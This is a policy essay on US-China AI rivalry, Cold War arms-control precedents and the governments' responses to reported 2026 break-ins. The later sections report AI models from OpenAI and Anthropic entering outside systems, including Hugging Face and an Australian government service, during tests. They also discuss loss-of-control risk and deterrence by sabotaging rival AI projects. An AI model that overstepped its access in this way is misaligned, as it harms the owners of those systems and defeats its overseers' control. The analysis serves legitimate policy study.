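Inspections have to show that a country is keeping its promise without exposing its other secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider the difficulty of doing both the main reason arms control is rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that agreements work best when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian uses and when the rest of the economy doesn't depend on it. AI fits both conditions poorly. Vaynman and Volpe call it an arms-control "dead zone" in Kreps and colleagues' collection, and suggest that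 leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognizable, for example with distinct hardware.

Katzke and Futerman agree that controlling AI in general would probably fail, but they are optimistic about controlling superintelligence because they expect a project to build it to look different from ordinary AI development. That expectation was reasonable in December 2024 but is now a weak point in their argument. Private companies train their best commercial models in the largest data centers, and according to Rendall and colleagues, AI coding agents already have a crucial role in building new AI. An inspector might have to decide whether a company was improving a product or starting an uncontrolled cycle of self-improvement, and the data centers would look the same in both cases. Better algorithms could eventually make these data centers unnecessary.

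An agreement would therefore have to cover how developers use their largest data centers as well as where they put them. That would expose more trade and military secrets, so governments would accept it only if they were very frightened of having no agreement. A warning shot might frighten them enough, as long as it did not also convince them that the other side would cheat.

Verification may also be a less reliable safeguard near the end of a race. Tan expects that if monitoring showed a rival to be years away, the leader could take its time over safety. But if it showed that the leader was weeks from success, the follower might deploy whatever it had. Inspections are therefore more useful if they start early and come with an agreement about what both sides will do when one gets close to success.

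### Keeping the peace by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more pessimistic about agreements. They argue that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would continue in secret. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI, because satellites could see its desert compound, many of the top researchers it needed would be Chinese citizens, and China would respond before it was finished.

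Their alternative is deterrence by the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin by secretly sabotaging the training of a threatening project's models, and in the extreme case would bomb its data centers. The three authors think the leading AI powers are already in this situation. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance what would provoke them, build data centers far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

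Katzke and Futerman count the same threat of attack as a drawback of racing, which seems the safer way to treat it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could stop a determined program, and find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they think a state might take the risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If states would attack only at that late stage, the threat would do little to prevent the earlier stages of a race.

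Nuclear deterrence also depends on knowing who fired. Mueller notes that an AI saboteur could stay hidden, which weakens the threat of punishment. The same uncertainty could also lead a state to retaliate for an accident. Suppose a fire destroyed a data center in Virginia, or a new model behaved strangely after a training run. If American officials believed that China was ready to sabotage their projects, they would have good reason to suspect sabotage and might attack in response.

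### The case for racing

The best argument for racing is that restraint achieves nothing if the rival will not stop. Armstrong and colleagues' game also supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a healthy lead leaves time for safety. At an enmity of 1, a country with a lead of 0.5 can be five times as safe as one with a lead of 0.1. Someone who believes China will build superintelligence as soon as it can would be right to want the larger lead.

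Leaders can also be too sympathetic to a rival. Jervis warns that those who are very alert to the security dilemma may treat an aggressor as a frightened defender. The British government had concluded that needless hostility helped cause the First World War, so in the 1930s it tried to satisfy Hitler's grievances. An American government that excused every Chinese program as a reaction to its own could make the same mistake.

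In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps makes the more unusual argument that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, because states will misjudge one another. She thinks a faster and more transparent race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed makes companies and countries neglect safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being transparent, but a crash program that began after a frightening incident would probably be fast and secret.

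The argument for racing to gain a lead has a similar weakness, because the rival can respond. Suppose a crash program increases the American lead from 0.4 to 0.5 but also convinces Chinese leaders that they cannot tolerate losing, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1. The leader's safety falls from 0.8 to 0.5 despite its larger lead. If China matches the program, the lead doesn't grow at all. Racing therefore makes most sense if China is already going as fast as it can, and the evidence on China's aims doesn't establish that.

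The leader also has to use its lead to work on safety. In the game it does so because it fears a disaster as much as anyone, but *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that officials in a real race might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

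Rendall and colleagues describe a "triple risk" in which a country that races could lose the race, start a war or lose control of its own AI. Winning would not protect it from losing control. They conclude that the United States should avoid provoking China and should share its safety research, because no country benefits when a rival loses control of its AI. The United States similarly told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

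This advice holds even if racing is unavoidable. In the earlier example, a country that put its own chance of safety at 50% and its rival's at 40% wanted to go first even if the prize was worth nothing. If shared research raised the rival's chance to 50%, that extra reason to hurry would disappear. Some safety research also makes AI more reliable and therefore more useful to an army, so governments would have to choose what to share. That choice would be much easier before an incident than in the weeks after one.

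## Crises that led rivals to cooperate

Between 1963 and 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union were still each other's main enemy, yet they joined several agreements that each followed a confrontation, an accident or an alarming discovery. Four of these cases, compared with two failures, suggest what would have to be in place for an AI incident to lead rivals to cooperate.

### The missile crisis

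On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval "quarantine" of the island, and American forces went to the alert level just below war. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered a settlement on 26 October, then demanded more the next day before Kennedy had replied. Soviet forces shot down a U-2 over Cuba that day, and Kennedy's advisers prepared to attack. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and his brother had privately told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey.

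The United States and the Soviet Union had each proposed something like the Washington-Moscow "hotline" before the Cuban missile crisis, which is usually credited with prompting it. *Hot Line Agreements*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, dates the American proposal to April 1962 and the Soviet one to July. Each was a small part of a general disarmament plan that had little chance of success, and Moscow would not separate its version from the rest. In December, after the crisis, the United States offered to agree on the line separately, and the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963. The link was a telegraph line, which Washington used during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to prevent misunderstandings about American fleet movements.

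Talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1955, and by the time the Soviets left the three-power negotiations in January 1962, the delegations had met 353 times, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. They disagreed about inspections. In 1960 the United States wanted 20 a year and the Soviet Union offered three. By February 1963 the United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that Moscow feared inspectors would discover how much it had exaggerated its arsenal.

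In July 1963 the American diplomat Averell Harriman and the British minister Lord Hailsham went to Moscow, where Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The three governments agreed to ban only nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes, stayed legal. The negotiators finished in ten days, and the three foreign ministers signed the treaty on 5 August.

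Both leaders had been frightened, but fear was probably not Khrushchev's only motive. In a cable quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, Harriman guessed that Khrushchev mainly wanted to isolate China, which was competing with him for leadership of the communist world and was certain to refuse the treaty.

### Collisions at sea

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships bumped each other, and their aircraft made mock attacks. On 25 May 1968 a Soviet bomber that had been flying close to the American carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The United States had proposed talks two months earlier, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. The negotiation then took two nine-day sessions. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* attributes this speed to the naval staffs, who conducted the talks and kept them out of politics.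 Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, ships that watch the other navy must keep a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects toward the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and the two navies meet every year to discuss them. Pedrozo (2012) reports in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. In 1973 nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean during that year's Arab-Israeli war, and there were no serious incidents.

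The yearly meetings continued even when relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules near the landing ship *Harlan County*. The Navy considered postponing the review due in May. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the review was the place to complain about violations. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish entertainment. The Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

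### Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. In a speech on 14 May, the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, accused the West of exploiting the accident but also called for an international early-warning system. A week later the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, decided to bring government experts together. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that experts from 62 countries met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on two texts by consensus. Governments adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion.

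The Convention on Early Notification requires a state to warn others immediately if an accident could spread dangerous radiation across a border. The state must report the time, place and nature of the accident and keep a contact available around the clock. A second convention sets out how states ask for and offer help.

The experts could work so fast because the IAEA had already done much of the preparatory work. Watanabe, in *Multilateral conventions*, traces that work back to model assistance agreements that the agency circulated in 1967. The agency published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984, and guidelines on which accidents states should report and what information they should exchange in 1985. The preamble to the assistance convention mentions the agency's work on such guidelines.

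Because the guidelines were voluntary, they had not obliged the Soviet Union to warn Sweden. Even the conventions left a large gap by not requiring states to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. The duty to notify covers reactors of every kind, nuclear fuel, radioactive waste and radioisotopes, while states "may" report other nuclear accidents. Soviet openness also had limits. At a meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts mainly blamed the reactor's operators, and the IAEA's advisers shifted much of the blame to the design only in 1992.

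### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments agreed in Vienna to cooperate on research but did not promise to cut CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, known as the "ozone hole".

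Mostafa Tolba, the head of the United Nations Environment Programme, pressed governments to go further, and Richard Benedick led the American negotiators. On 16 September 1987, two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries had to halve their use of CFCs by 1999, poorer countries got ten more years, and members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out. The negotiators mostly left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their bargaining because scientists had not yet proved what caused it, but the hole probably helped by making the public pay attention.

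DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, said in 1986 that it could supply substitutes within about five years if regulation made them worth selling. European governments with chemical industries to protect resisted limits on CFCs most strongly. The Soviet Union joined the Montreal Protocol after winning an exception for factories it was already building. The ozone case is therefore weaker evidence of how military rivals behave than the other three cases.

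### Two failures

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations for an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining. No great power could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. Zaidi and Dafoe, in a study Hatz cites, blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, emphasize that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. In August 1945 Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a Soviet bomb.

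Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which became possible when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading. If the United States responded to an AI incident by proposing to freeze every country's AI at its current level, China would have good reason to see the proposal as another Baruch Plan.

COVID-19 is the more troubling failure, because binding rules already existed. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak might become an international emergency. But until 20 January 2020, Chinese officials played down evidence that the virus spread between people. The authorities also temporarily closed a Shanghai laboratory after it published the virus's genome on 11 January. In March, a Chinese Foreign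 Ministry spokesman suggested that the American army had brought the virus to Wuhan, and President Trump called it the "Chinese virus". That summer, Trump began withdrawing the United States from the WHO.

Rivals can cooperate against disease. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign that eradicated smallpox in the 1970s. But nobody accused either country of starting the disease, and a cheap vaccine existed.

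### What separates them

The table marks six conditions that might explain the difference. Some entries are debatable, especially those about what leaders felt.

| Condition | Missile crisis | Collisions at sea | Chernobyl | Ozone | Baruch Plan | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard both sides feared | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| No rival to blame | Absent | Absent | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
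| Leaders personally frightened | Present | Absent | Present | Absent | Absent | Unclear |
| Drafts and expert networks in place | Present | Partly | Present | Present | Absent | Partly |
| Cheap verification | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Substitutes available, or none needed | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent | Absent |

Rivals faced a shared hazard in every case, so it cannot explain why some efforts failed. The efforts that succeeded were those in which each side could check on the other and keep an alternative to what it gave up. Both sides could see a ship that came too close, and Swedish detectors could pick up Soviet fallout. Countries that stopped testing in the air could test underground, and a navy could still watch its rival from farther away. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, asked the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up building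 a bomb that its rival already had. In early 2020, nobody outside China could check what Chinese doctors knew.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table has only six cases and whoever fills it in already knows how they ended. A more cautious conclusion is that governments cooperated when they had to give up little. Frightened leaders and prepared drafts seem to have mattered more for how quickly governments agreed than for whether they did. The nuclear accident conventions took five months and the hotline almost eight. The rules for ships, an issue that never alarmed either leader much, took more than four years from the first American proposal, though Moscow spent most of that time deciding whether to talk.

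For AI, agreements that require little sacrifice would include reporting accidents and keeping AI agents away from power grid controls. Limits on training the most capable models would require large sacrifices from both countries and be hard to verify, so a frightening incident would probably have to create much more pressure for them.

### What cooperation did not stop

None of these agreements ended an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing nuclear weapons underground until the early 1990s. FAS notes that the sea agreement did not affect the size or weapons of either fleet. The Soviet nuclear stockpile peaked at roughly 40,000 warheads in 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident.

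The Cuban missile crisis seems to have encouraged both cooperation and racing. It persuaded Moscow that it needed both a hotline to Washington and more missiles. Soon afterward, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, and around 1970 the Soviet Union overtook the United States in long-range land-based missiles. After an AI incident, Washington and Beijing could likewise set up an emergency line and expand their AI programs in the same year.

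The four successes are also a biased sample, since people remember crises that led to treaties. In Sears's wider set of ten attempts to have something treated as a threat to humanity, six failed. Crises similar to the successful ones have also failed to produce lasting cooperation. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American reconnaissance plane near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the American crew for eleven days. The two countries had signed an agreement on maritime safety consultations in 1998 and discussed the collision under it, but Chinese vessels obstructed American surveillance ships again in 2009.

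Pedrozo, who took part in the 1998 negotiations, explains why copying the 1972 agreement would not have helped. The American and Soviet navies both wanted freedom to sail anywhere, whereas China considered American surveillance near its coast illegitimate. Much of the harassment also came from fishing boats and civilian patrol ships, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover. His view that a deal would give China's navy undeserved status is less persuasive, since refusing to talk does not make the encounters safer, and the two governments did agree on rules for them in 2014. AI has a similar problem with civilians, because private companies build the models and a promise between two armed forces would leave out most of the systems likely to cause an incident.

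### Drafts for an AI incident

An AI equivalent of the IAEA's guidelines would specify which incidents governments should report to one another and what should happen next. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and tests them on ten cases. Three kinds of event qualify immediately, even if nobody has been hurt: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. The precedent is the WHO's rule that a government must report even a single case of smallpox.

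Current laws mostly apply only after harm occurs. California's 2025 law on the largest AI developers counts the theft of model weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and by then the thief already has the model. Gomez and colleagues group small incidents that share a cause, so a flaw that led one AI agent to commit minor break-ins in ten countries could count as a single serious event.

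Under their criteria, five of the ten cases called for an international response, two called for information sharing, and three were discarded. One of the discarded cases involved military AI, which existing regulations exempt. This exemption resembles the gap for nuclear weapons accidents, and it would exclude some of the incidents most likely to frighten a rival. A state-sponsored spying campaign was placed in the top category. The nuclear model fits that case badly, because the notification convention relies on the responsible state to warn its neighbors, and a state is unlikely to report its own spying.

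The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). These deadlines run from when a company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in a day after making the connection, so it would have met the deadline even though the break-in had begun twelve days earlier. A useful rule would also require companies to check whether their models were involved in an incident.

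*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry where laboratories, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for how they would respond to specific events. Those that failed to act as planned might forfeit a bond. The paper cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people who wanted to cooperate stopped contributing when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay. Nobody knows where that threshold is for AI, but published plans would at least show each party what the others intended. Because a public authority would run the registry, Chinese companies would presumably file only if Beijing set up its own and the two governments exchanged the contents.

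Governments can also plan for the wrong crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that Britain's planning for pandemic influenza did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. In the United States, 12 of the 15 scenarios used for national emergency planning involved terrorism. The paper recommends testing what a government can do against a wide range of imagined AI crises. In its small pilot, joint action with other countries ranked near the top under almost every way of setting priorities, but the ranking is tentative because the pilot rated only 13 of 65 capabilities. Such testing would at least reveal what a government doesn't know how to do.

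The most ambitious draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proceeds in stages. The early stages include secure lines between senior American and Chinese officials and advance notice of the largest training runs, and a formal agreement comes last. The hotline's history supports this order, since it succeeded only after Washington separated it from general disarmament. An early stage that either government could accept without committing to the final one would have the best chance after a shock.

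Hastings-Woodhouse suggests what the United States could do if an imminent catastrophe forced an American AGI project to stop. It would tell China about the pause, ideally offer evidence that China could verify, and seek a treaty to stop such systems from spreading. Sharing the evidence could be the hardest part. Ding, another scholar in Hatz's review, found that sharing complex nuclear safety technology took a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Showing what made a model dangerous might also teach China how to build one.

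A first report after an accident can be much simpler. The nuclear convention asks for the "assumed or established" cause, so a state can send its warning before it finishes investigating. Under a similar rule, Washington could tell Beijing on the night of the Columbus blackout which model the agent used and what commands it had sent, and leave blame for later.

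## How Washington and Beijing responded to the AI break-ins of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Within two weeks Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered outside systems during tests, and by 9 September it had identified four such incidents, Chen reported in Global Times. These break-ins were probably the clearest warning shots so far. They alarmed many people without killing anyone, and the models were American, so nobody could plausibly blame China. Over the next four months Washington and Beijing agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither gave up any part of the competition.

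### Washington

President Trump's advisers invited staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to a meeting on 4 August about voluntary safety testing, according to Reuters' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump White House* (2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026) explains that the main subject was the testing framework that Trump's June order had already required, so the break-ins made this work more urgent but did not start it. OpenAI and Anthropic understandably complained that the government reviewed models inconsistently, since the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models overnight in June. Lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy, while companies suggested ideas that would let them keep receiving federal contracts, according to Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*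 (2026).

Officials outside the White House treated the break-ins mainly as a company's failure. The Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general opened inquiries into OpenAI. Because they could legally question an American company, they did not need a foreign enemy to explain what had happened. Their interest did not turn into a push for federal rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress would not lead on regulating AI safety. Two weeks later, in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, Gold (2026) expected politicians to celebrate the technology executives visiting Washington more than reprimand them.

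The debate turned to China when people proposed remedies. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, but he wanted democratic countries to slow down only as much as they could without losing the American lead over China. He thought a Chinese advantage would threaten national security.

Such a slowdown uses up the lead. Suppose the best American model is 8 points ahead on some test and both countries are gaining 2 points a month. If American laboratories halved their pace and Chinese ones did not, the lead would disappear in eight months. If Chinese progress depends partly on copying American models, it might fall to 1.5 points a month, and the lead would last sixteen months. Amodei's condition therefore allows some extra time for safety work, but how much depends on how fast China would progress without American help, which nobody has measured.

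Trump rejected even a limited slowdown. On 13 September he said the United States was leading China in AI and he wanted to keep it that way, because whoever wins the AI race "wins". He called critics of AI "very negative forces" and said the scenarios they feared would not happen, but he also promised guardrails. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a few days earlier that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter", according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

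This attitude predated the break-ins. *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported Bessent's view on 24 June, four weeks before OpenAI's admission. He did not change his mind after hearing that American models had attacked American companies. China became the main argument against slowing down without anyone needing to accuse it of causing the incident. Amodei and Trump disagreed about how much of the lead to give up for safety, but both treated losing it as unacceptable.

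### Beijing

Until the summer, Chinese officials had worried more about deepfakes and children's safety than about AI that people could not control. That began to change as American models became better at hacking. In mid-September the head of China's spy agency warned that AI could endanger national security, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). Programmers in California had also announced that they had used AI to build a program that could spread through millions of accounts on WeChat, an app central to daily life in China. They did not release it. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told AFP that "warning shots" and rapid progress had made AI safety a higher priority for the government.

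AI can threaten a country's security through the technology itself or through a rival that has a better version of it. Jia Zijian, the founder of a Singapore AI company, described both dangers to AFP. If AI learned to crack critical passwords, he said, Americans would feel exposed when China's abilities were strong, and China would be vulnerable if its defenses were weak and America's abilities were strong. This security dilemma gives Beijing a reason to want both talks with Washington and stronger models.

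In September China also published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, in Chinese and English. In the Bloomberg Opinion column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) quotes the framework's description of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and its call for vigilance about whether AI could exceed human control. A later column, *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), describes loss of control as an explicit addition to the framework. The break-ins may have strengthened the wording, but the new version is weak evidence of a reaction to them. Officials had issued the earlier versions in September 2024 and September 2025, so the third came on schedule, and the first had already mentioned AI that escapes control.

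Chinese officials accepted that AI was dangerous but distrusted Americans who warned about it. On 14 September Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would hamper global governance. He was responding to Amodei's proposal for a slowdown designed to keep China behind, so his irritation is understandable. Sun Chenghao, a security specialist at Tsinghua University, told AFP that China feared "security" might become a tool for restricting its technology.

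Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worried Americans, and said its makers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks". He acknowledged the need for balance, but his remarks still show how an AI incident in one country can become an argument for acceleration in the other. If only the leading country has such incidents, the other can see its own lack of them as a sign that it is behind.

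Some Chinese companies still became more careful. According to an analysis Thorbecke cites, developers published safety reports for only 3.6% of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. That autumn, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside tests of its most serious risks, and DeepSeek hired outsiders to test whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Officials also announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. Thorbecke argues that a Communist Party so attached to control has little reason to tolerate machines that nobody controls. The party's desire for control seems a firmer basis for cooperation than goodwill toward Washington, but it could also lead China to build a safety system without sharing anything with foreigners.

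### The alert channel

The July break-ins gave a specific subject to talks that Washington and Beijing had already planned. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the new channels would achieve.

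On 20 September Bessent and the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc 2026) reported that he presented this as a line of communication rather than a treaty. Greer said that export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not part of the talks, though reopening them had been Beijing's most consistent aim. China did not respond publicly to the proposal that day.

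It accepted within a week. On 26 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of dialogue by the end of November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments used different names for the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), called it an "AI Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported. The difference may be harmless, but a dialogue about superintelligence could reasonably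 leave out a power company's faulty software, which a dialogue about AI would have to cover.

There is no public evidence yet that the channel works. By 17 November neither government had said who would staff it, which incidents qualified or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By contrast, the text of the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents answered most of these questions. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria for alerts or a common understanding of how to respond, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

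Even with clear rules, the channel might have done little in July. Bessent described it as a way for either government to report a serious incident involving its own models. But OpenAI took eleven days to realize that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so Washington could have sent Beijing a useful alert only about a day before OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly. If the victim had been a bank in Shanghai, Chinese investigators would have spent those eleven days studying an automated attack from American software without hearing from Washington.

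The delay can be longer. EconoTimes reported in November that an OpenAI model had entered nonpublic parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The channel would help in such cases only if governments reported suspicious events before they knew who was responsible, and companies searched their test records for intrusions abroad.

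A crisis line also depends on the other side answering. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, the Pentagon tried to reach its Chinese counterparts on one, and Beijing declined the call. Thorbecke adds that such channels work only after something has gone wrong, and would prefer companies and researchers to exchange information directly. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warned that distrust could slow even that. A small monthly exchange would also show whether the other side responds.

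### Shenzhen

Before the next summit, Bessent told an audience in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China had not mentioned such work in its public summary of the September agreement.

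On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. The limits on renting could matter a great deal because Chinese companies rely heavily on computing power rented abroad. The department acted during a scandal over Nvidia-related spying allegations, which China called groundless. This timing makes it hard to attribute the curbs to the break-ins.

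Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. China's official account said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" and keep AI "always under human control". Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details.

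The most specific commitment came from Bessent in a television interview the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target in a minor skirmish would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. Udinmwen noted on 28 November in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

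The pledge is also hard to verify, because an inspector cannot tell from a missile's wreckage whether an officer approved the launch. But it extends a November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A rule about all major military operations would cover far more situations, if the two armed forces ever wrote it down.

In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. He saw no conflict with the military pledge, and strictly speaking there is none, because two countries can keep officers in charge of missiles while each tries to build the better AI. So the pledge does nothing to slow the competition.

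### Why alerts and competition advanced together

The simplest explanation is that Washington and Beijing agreed to an alert channel because, as in the Cold War cases, it required little sacrifice. Neither government had to give up a chip or a training run, and Washington had taken export controls, which would have required the largest concession, out of the talks. The channel therefore does not prove that a warning shot can slow a race.

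Several other conditions helped. The table compares the July break-ins with the 2025 spying campaign that used Claude and with an imagined break-in by a Chinese laboratory's model. The last column is a prediction.

| | Spying campaign, disclosed November 2025 | Break-ins, disclosed July 2026 | Imagined Chinese break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker of the model | American | American | Chinese |
| Human intent to attack | Yes | No | No, but Washington might doubt it |
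| Who holds the best evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic | A company in China |
| Trade truce | In force | In force | In force |
| Main response in Washington | Hearings about China, then looser chip sales | Inquiries into OpenAI, then an alert channel | Bans on Chinese models, tighter chip controls |

The American origin of the break-ins probably mattered most to how the debate began. Washington had nobody abroad to punish, and it could propose alerts without seeming to accuse Beijing. The proposal also admitted, in effect, that Washington might have the most to report. Mikhail Gorbachev was in a similar position in 1986, when he called for an early-warning system after a Soviet reactor exploded.

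The trade truce gave both governments a reason to avoid a quarrel. It was due to end on 10 November, as was China's suspension of its export limits on rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need. The officials who discussed AI alerts were mostly trade negotiators, and the leaders extended the truce by two months during the September summit. But the truce cannot fully explain the response, because it was also in force when Anthropic disclosed the spying campaign in 2025, and no alert channel followed. The truce by itself seems to have prevented retaliation but not led to cooperation.

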